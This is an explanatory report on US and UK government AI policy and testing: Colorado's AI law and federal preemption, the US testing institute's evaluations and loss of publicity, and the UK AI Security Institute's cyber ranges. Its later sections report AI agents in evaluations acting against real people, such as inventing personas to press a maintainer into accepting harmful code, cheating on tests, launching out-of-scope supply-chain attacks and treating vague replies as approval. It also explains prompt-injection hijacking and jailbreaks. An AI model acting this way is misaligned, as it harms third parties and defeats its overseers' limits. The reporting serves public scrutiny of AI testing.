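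In his executive order of December 2025, President Trump made the related objection that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a differential impact (quoted in Jacobs, *xAI sues Colorado over AI law*). This could happen if a state demanded equal average scores from a model that accurately predicts which borrowers will repay. But the 2024 law required reasonable care against unlawful differences, which is a much weaker requirement than equal results. Many scores also aren't true or false. If a vendor stops counting commute length, for example, it changes what raises a person's score, but the new score isn't a false statement about that person.

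### The equal-protection argument

The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring and permitting discrimination based on race, sex and religion. Six weeks later, the Office of Legal Counsel made much the same argument against the federal rules on hiring.

The department and xAI also attacked an exemption in the law, which didn't count it as discrimination if a company used AI to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The exemption was probably the law's weakest point. Advertising a job more widely to reach more Black applicants is fairly uncontroversial, but "expanding" a pool of customers might also include approving more loans for one race than another. Colorado could have deleted the exemption and kept the rest of the law.

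xAI made two further claims. It said the law regulated business outside Colorado, since the company has no office there, and that key terms were too vague. The vagueness claim is stronger for "historical discrimination" than for "algorithmic discrimination", which the law did define.

Weiser's office declined to comment on the suit, and he didn't have to answer these claims in court because the joint motion suspended the deadlines in the case. Most of the law's public defence came from civil-rights and privacy groups. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that states must be able to protect residents from harmful technology, and regrets the loss of "many important safety and testing requirements". EPIC notes that the repeal may have made some or all of the constitutional claims moot, but doesn't answer them one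 by one.

That seems right for most of them. The 2026 law has no duty of care against algorithmic discrimination and no diversity exemption, so little remains of the equal-protection claim. It also excludes chatbots that nobody markets or sets up for important decisions, if the terms of use forbid using their answers to make such decisions. xAI could probably keep Grok outside the law by adding that ban to its terms. It could still object to the documents that developers of covered software must give their clients, but these are more like a product manual than a political opinion.

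The case is still open because the April order also covers any replacement passed in 2026. xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask for an injunction, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), which makes the deadline 17 December if counted from 19 November. If xAI files, Weiser can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules, and he can never penalise violations from before then. Companies might therefore have to give people notices from 1 January but face no penalty for withholding them.

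### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The Justice Department's intervention was part of a wider push for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In summer 2025 the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 against Senator Ted Cruz's proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years and to withhold federal money from those that did. Polis had publicly supported a ten-year moratorium, while Weiser and 39 other attorneys general opposed it. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) describes how a second attempt failed in December. Butler directs EPIC and has campaigned against preemption throughout.

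On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Weiser threatened to sue over the money. The task force needs a court to strike down a state law, and the Colorado case was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order. The Commerce Department's list had still not appeared in May 2026, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

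In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page framework for legislation. Under this framework, states could still enforce general laws against fraud and protect consumers, but they could not regulate AI development or penalise a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its product, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Such a law might protect a vendor whose client discriminates with its software, contrary to Colorado's rule on shared fault.

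On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement declaring that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. Implied preemption means that a federal law overrides a state law without an explicit provision, because a company can't comply with both or because the state law obstructs the federal one. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that the proposal named Colorado's 2024 law, which the state had repealed seven weeks earlier. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Whether or not EPIC is right, a policy statement doesn't bind a court.

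Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have worked on a compromise. Their June 2026 draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, but not how people use them. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes it as barring new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The bill preserves general laws and rules for deployers, so most of Colorado's new law would remain in force.

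The technology industry's best argument for preemption is that a company with customers in all 50 states may face 50 definitions of the same product, which costs small firms most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, made this argument at a debate on 1 December. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress hadn't, and that three years "is a lifetime in AI". Colorado's experience gives some support to both arguments. The state wrote a law that its governor found unworkable, but it revised that law while Congress was still discussing drafts.

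The elections of November 2026 weakened the case for broad preemption in Congress. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it preempts only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Trump could veto the bill, and Democrats alone would lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

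In early December 2026, no federal statute preempted state AI laws in general. The task force and the Federal Trade Commission can continue without a vote in Congress, but they need a court to accept their arguments. Colorado repealed the law they had chosen as their main example before a judge could consider it.

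## The US institute for testing frontier models: what it found and how it lost its public role

While the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI development, the federal government relied largely on a small institute inside NIST to check frontier models. The institute depended on developers' cooperation, but it published some of its results until White House officials told it to stop in June 2026.

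### Origin and agreements

The institute began under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order gave NIST much of the work of developing tests for AI systems, and the Commerce Department, to which NIST belongs, set up the AI Safety Institute to do it. The order also used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. The institute had no power to make developers hand over their models, so it had to negotiate with them for access.

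In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements made no provision for informing the public about the tests and didn't cover every frontier developer. Coverage widened on 5 May 2026, when the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also hand over new models before release so that government scientists could look for security flaws.

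A developer that signs gives up some time and secrecy. In return, it gets a second opinion from people who have no stake in the launch date, and it can fix problems before customers or attackers find them. This probably explains why OpenAI later became one of the institute's strongest defenders.

### How a test runs

Once a developer has signed an agreement, it gives the institute access to a model, often a version with weakened safeguards. The staff run the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method. A cybersecurity benchmark might require the model to find and exploit flaws in practice programs. The staff compare the model's scores with those of other models, and in separate tests they try to get past the safeguards. They then give the developer their findings.

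The institute needs no agreement with the developer to test an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Leading Chinese developers release many of their models this way. These models are the easiest to report on publicly, because the institute has promised no one confidentiality and other researchers can repeat the test.

Benchmark scores can be imprecise estimates of a model's ability. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tasks, and the evaluator wants to know how it would do on other tasks of the same kind. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the true rate could easily lie between 61% and 79%, and a rival that solves 75 isn't clearly better. But if the evaluator cares only about those 100 tasks, and the model always gives the same answers, 70% is the exact result. NIST lists, among the institute's publications, guidance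 that evaluators should state explicitly which statistical model they use to analyse their results.

### What the published evaluations found

In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both. The US institute's best-known later work concerns Chinese models.

In September 2025 the institute compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The comparison used 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

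The institute also found the DeepSeek models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking. An attacker hijacks an AI agent by planting instructions in something the agent reads. For instance, an agent sorting a user's email might open a message containing instructions to forward the user's passwords. Hijacking mainly harms the user. In a jailbreak, the user phrases a forbidden request so that the model answers it anyway, and the harm falls mainly on other people.

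The hijacking result is probably the most useful part of the evaluation for a company choosing a model to build into a product. The jailbreaking result matters less for an open-weight model, because a determined criminal can download the model and train away its safeguards.

The DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. A buyer can't tell from that ratio how common the problem is, since it could mean 4% of answers against 1%, or 40% against 10%. But it does support the institute's concern about censorship. A government has a reasonable interest in knowing whether a widely used product repeats another government's propaganda.

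NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concludes that DeepSeek's models were behind in "performance, cost, security and adoption". Two of the institute's criteria, cost and adoption, had little to do with whether a model is dangerous. Adoption does affect how many people a security flaw could harm, though, and downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

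The institute then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones.

In April 2026 the institute evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. It combined results from a set of benchmarks into one measure of capability and used it to track the best publicly released American and Chinese models over time. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts the Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with the best American models of late summer 2025.

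An average like this helps track competition between countries but is less useful for judging danger, because a model could be eight months behind overall and only two months behind at writing malicious code. The comparison also used publicly released models, so it left out any models American developers had built but not released.

To learn what the institute found in recent American models, the public has to rely on system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Transformer checked the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Both cards listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found and none that the US institute had found. The US institute may have found some and reported them privately, and companies decide what to include in their cards. But the public had no evidence that the American tests had made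 these models safer.

### The changes of 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. This ended the duty to report safety tests but did not close the institute, because the Commerce Department could keep it running and the companies' agreements with it were voluntary.

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, resigned in February 2025. Some staff also left, though the Associated Press does not say how many. An office of about 30 people can lose much of its knowledge of one subject, such as biological weapons, when two or three of them leave. The institute did keep some well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions and was still the institute's head of AI safety in July 2026.

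In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised they would no longer limit innovators.

According to the statement, the institute's voluntary work with developers was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The institute was also to check foreign AI systems for backdoors (hidden ways in) and other covert behaviour, measure how widely people used those systems, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad.

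The three named risks don't include discrimination. NIST had already narrowed its plans to safety and security under Biden, so the renaming changed less in this respect than it might seem. The new emphasis on demonstrable risks may have mattered more, because it gave the institute less reason to study dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The institute could still study them, since the named risks were only examples.

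The institute also became "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. An office that helps American companies compete has a reason to judge them leniently and their foreign rivals harshly. The DeepSeek results may well be accurate, and anybody with enough computing power can check many of them. But publishing the weaknesses of Chinese models while discussing those of American models in private gives the public a lopsided picture, whatever the institute's motives.

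### Two directors and a deleted web page

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the institute's director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. A director judging his former employer's models is a fair concern, but Burns's time at Anthropic was already known when he got the job.

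His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman still held both posts in November.

The announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that by 11 May the page led to an error message and later to the institute's general website. The department didn't explain this at the time. The Journal's sources said that White House officials had ordered the removal because they were still working on an executive order about frontier models. Deleting the announcement did not by itself cancel the agreements, so the companies may have gone on handing over models, but outsiders could no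 longer tell whether they had.

### What the June 2026 order requires

Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had called him. The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut this to 30 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

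Commentators have described those 30 days in contradictory ways. The summary of Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the review voluntary and then describes the order as "requiring developers to submit their systems" 30 days before public release. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), settles the matter. Section 3 sets out these rules:

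- Federal agencies design a "voluntary framework" under which developers "would be able to" give the government access to certain models.
- The access lasts "up to 30 days", so 30 days is the maximum and a shorter review is possible.
- The period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release may come later still.
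- Nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model.

A developer can therefore refuse the review or release a model the reviewers dislike without violating the order. The Congressional Research Service also reads the review as voluntary and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks.

A refusal might still be unwise, because the order rules out a licence only under its own section 3 and leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact. Soon afterwards the administration used such powers to make Anthropic suspend access to a model. For fear of similar action, a company may hand over its next model without being ordered to.

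The order also specifies who does the testing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, determines which models count as "covered frontier models". He uses a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities" and consults several named officials. The order doesn't mention the institute, and NIST's director isn't one of those officials, though the agencies that design the overall process must consult him.

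Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but could help make a nerve agent would fall outside the framework. The institute, whose remit covers chemical and biological weapons, could still test such a model under its agreements, but the order gives developers no particular reason to cooperate.

### The halt to public reports

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the institute to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. The institute could still test models and work with other agencies.

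The Journal describes a dispute inside the administration. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in the evaluation of models. Other officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing. Sacks warned that too much testing would slow down new products, whoever was in charge. OpenAI wanted the institute to have more money and responsibilities, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised the institute's tests as sophisticated. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, since a civilian office that advises developers is easier for them to deal with than an intelligence agency that may decide their models are dangerous.

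In November the Associated Press reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking for an explanation since August. The DeepSeek V4 Pro report was the newest evaluation on NIST's list of the institute's announcements in early June. Another NIST list, from mid-August, included a joint exercise with the UK institute, but the exercise may have taken place before the halt. A chemistry benchmark that appeared in October came from the institute's partner company, Scale AI.

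Officials had said they needed to halt the reports to put the order into effect. That was a plausible reason to pause for a few weeks, since two offices might otherwise have published conflicting verdicts on the same model. It became less convincing when the administration finished the framework on 1 August and the reports still didn't resume.

### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

That same summer, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, the government's most forceful action against an American frontier model. Officials were worried because Mythos could carry out cyberattacks. Export controls normally restrict which foreign buyers may receive a technology, but these forced Anthropic to take a model offline.

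The decision formally belonged to the department that houses the institute, but according to Transformer it came out of a struggle among people the president listened to. They included Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders, while Lutnick seems to have had less influence. The institute had apparently tested the model only days before it went offline, and Fall had been briefed on the model's technical capabilities. Politico named officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department as taking part in the White House's first discussions of what to do, but did not name Fall. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

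Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, kept pushing for terms closer to Sacks's views. The administration also delayed and then approved GPT-5.6, again with the institute playing only a minor role.

Transformer's account relies partly on anonymous sources, and officials may have used the institute's results more than they admitted. Testing bodies often find problems that nobody has the power to act on. Here the government clearly had the power to take a model away from its users, but if the account is broadly right, the institute's evaluation seems to have had little effect on how it used that power. The company and its customers couldn't check the government's reasons, because the institute could no longer publish its assessment.

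### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework on time and invited companies to a briefing on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the details before that day, and that people expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. A company that wasn't invited would have to decide whether to volunteer without being able to read about the process.

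More than a month later, the government hadn't published the testing framework. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even say whether one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows OpenAI submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. He called the process "productive", but nobody outside it can tell whether the reviewers found anything or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result.

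*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. Protect Democracy showed them to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Marcus also claims that Trump is regulating AI after all, with a secret system for deciding which models developers can release. The order gives reviewers no such power, though the action against Mythos and Fable shows why he might think it does.

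The two sides reached an agreement about the records in September, but around the start of November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office was refusing to produce key documents.

### The case for secrecy and its critics

Defenders of secrecy can argue that a detailed report on how well a model breaks into computers might help someone use it for that purpose. The government may also want to use those abilities for defence or its own cyber operations. Semafor's *View* argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, which it would want to keep private anyway. It suggests that critics expect too much, because no government agency can yet certify a model as safe, so there is little to hide.

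Confidentiality can also improve the tests. Developers will be more willing to show unreleased models to people who can't pass on trade secrets, and the order requires protection for such secrets. A benchmark loses its value if developers can train their models on the questions.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that details useful for an attack should remain classified. But the public also doesn't know the criteria, which companies take part, who evaluates the models or who gets early access. People may therefore suspect that the government approves a model because its developer has friends in the White House, or objects to one, as it did with Mythos and Fable, because of a grudge. While this information stays secret, the government can't show that its decisions were fair, even if its evaluators did everything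 properly.

NIST's face recognition tests are a good precedent for a compromise. NIST keeps the photographs secret but publishes the method and each product's error rates. The government could likewise keep the attack tasks secret and publish the definition of a covered model, the number of models it has reviewed and a general verdict on each. A developer who knew the threshold could design a model to fall just below it. But the administration has briefed the leading developers, and the order lets it share its assessments with them, so secrecy mainly withholds the threshold from people who have no model to adjust.

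Publishing the framework would still leave part of the problem, because the NSA's director helps to set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. It suggests that government-funded research centres that already handle secret work, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the evaluation standards. NIST would publish the qualifications for "trusted partners", so that a hospital or a power company could check whether it was eligible for early access. The federal agencies would keep the final decision.

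The federation admits that this would add some time and cost. The centres don't depend on developers for money, which is an advantage over most private auditors. But they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the AI companies than of the agency whose standards they were assessing.

### Reporting to the White House

In autumn 2026 the institute received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The institute is still formally a division of the Commerce Department, but in November two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The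 White House didn't answer specific questions about the institute and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report he had commissioned on risks.

The arrangement has reasonable arguments in its favor. The institute had good researchers but little influence, as the Mythos affair showed, and people who report to the White House may find it easier to be heard or to get a larger budget. Evaluating frontier models also involves the military, the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments, which the White House is well placed to coordinate.

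Critics worry that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement would also make it hard to find out who had asked for a change. This risk was smaller while the institute published its reports, because outside researchers could compare its conclusions with their own. The halt in publication and the new reporting line are more worrying together than either would be alone.

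Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy organisation, argues that the administration increasingly treats the safety of AI models as a matter of national security, which calls for secrecy and leaves little room for consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The June order supports his point, since its test for frontier models doesn't cover any of the three.

### The budget and the bills in Congress

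Published figures for the institute's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress gives the institute $10 million a year. It has also borrowed $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances government computer projects, and is spreading the loan over two years. This brings its 2026 budget to $15 million, according to Transformer. The Associated Press counts only the yearly allocation and puts the institute's budget at one-eighth of the UK institute's, while Transformer includes the loan and puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. The two comparisons are consistent, since they imply a British budget of about $80 million and somewhat under $90 million, respectively.

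No statute sets out the institute's present duties, so a commerce secretary can rename it and rewrite its tasks in a press release, as Lutnick did. Members of Congress have worked on two bills that would change this.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June 2026, would write the institute's current work into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some members wanted more, but a procedural rule prevented them from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling. The bill also calls for a study of whether the institute should leave NIST and receive further powers. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, expects the money could let the testing institute do "a little bit better, and a little bit more" than it does now.

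The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have gone further. It would have authorised $100 million and moved the institute out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department. The institute would also have licensed and overseen private organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would have needed a licensed auditor but could have ignored the auditor's recommendations. Most Democrats disliked the draft's preemption of state laws, which left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, so Obernolte and Trahan tried to pass parts of it separately.

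Some members have discussed moving the institute to another department. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with testing the most successful companies' AI systems for danger. The Energy Department has experience with national security and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. The State Department and the Pentagon are also possibilities, although a move to the Pentagon would probably make the institute even less likely to publish its findings.

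A statute would make the institute harder to abolish and might help it recruit. It would do less to prevent a repeat of the events of 2026 unless Congress added specific protections. The president could still remove the director, and the White House could still ask the institute's staff to report informally. The most direct remedy for the halt to public reports would be to require the institute to publish a summary of each evaluation by a fixed date, with an exception for classified details. Congress could also require developers to submit their models for evaluation. The Congressional Research Service mentions a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

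Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

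## The UK AI Security Institute: a better-funded tester without legal powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has several times as much money as its American counterpart and still publishes its findings. But its legal position is no stronger, because it has no statutory powers and developers give it their models voluntarily.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak explained the reasons for the institute in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), a few days before its launch. He said that only the developers were testing the safety of AI, and that they were competing to build the best models quickly, so the country shouldn't rely on "them marking their own homework". He also thought that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. But his answer was "not to rush to regulate", and the new institute had no power to stop the release of a model it tested.

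### Money, people and access

The British institute has about $80 million a year, judging by a comparison with the US institute in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Transformer reports that the institute has more than three times as many staff as the American one, which probably means around 100. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became interim director. Connections like these may explain why the rest of the government listens to the institute.

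Under voluntary agreements, major developers let the institute test models before release. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The institute wrote in a letter that month that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes an American block on foreign testing bodies.

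On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long such access would last. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so even with a bigger budget the institute depends on foreign companies for access to the latest models.

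The institute's tests differ from a developer's mainly because the institute has no product to launch and gives the same tasks to models from competing companies. As a trusted partner, it can also switch off a developer's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, to find out what the model can do without them.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

For its most demanding cybersecurity tests, the institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A complete attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours.

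In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts.

These results don't show which of the two models is better. If each attempt is independent, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The institute's shorter tasks don't show which is better either. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. But the institute had earlier given Mythos Preview 73%, so the ranking depends on which Mythos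 Preview score one uses.

The Last Ones was also easier than many real targets, because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which concerns industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems. A month later, a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

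The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected range with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The typical run cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also solved the range in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

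Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats. Zero Energy had automated protection but no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than the institute had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The result does show how quickly a test can become too easy. If the best models succeed every time, their success rates no longer show which is more capable, and the institute has to build a harder test.

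### The 122 runs with internet access

In July 2026 the institute lost control of an evaluation. It was comparing an old range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the classifiers and given the AI agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published that August, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. The worst incident involved an open-source project, a program that outsiders can help to write. One agent wanted the project to adopt harmful code and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm. It had noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers.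 It stopped all the runs within an hour.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in the same run. The rates are more informative than the totals:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The programmer Simon Willison found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising", since the institute had given the agents internet access and removed the filters. The institute accepts part of this criticism. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough. It also had a warning, since it reported on 21 July that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, as its list of posts shows.

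But internet access alone can't explain why Mythos 5 misbehaved so much more often than the others. One possible reason is that Mythos 5 had more of the runs in which the instructions wrongly made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. Agents sometimes broke the rules, though, even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The institute couldn't tell whether the agents understood that their targets were real.

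The institute promised tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during each run, and checks that every task is solvable. It also planned an independent review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The institute itself chose METR, and the two were still discussing what the review would cover. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents that summer, so public testers seem to need outside checks as much as companies do.

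### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

The institute's next major test recreated this kind of situation in a simulation, with the agents kept off the internet. It measured how often a model would carry out a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked the models to do this, and the targets were outside the limits of the task. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

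The institute then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

The classifiers were off again, so the figures don't apply to the product OpenAI's customers use. Astra may also have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it. The institute thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, but the test can't show how often it would.

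OpenAI's launch announcement made Astra appear much better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while the institute had found that Astra attacked more often. In the company's own test, Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both sets of results may be correct, since the tests were different. The announcement left out independent findings of simulated supply-chain attacks, though OpenAI described them in the longer system card, as Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out.

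### What developers changed

In December 2025 the government reported that the institute's testers needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement, although the testers could still get around every system's safeguards. Developers had worked with the institute on their safeguards, but they also improve them on their own, so the figure doesn't show how much the institute contributed.

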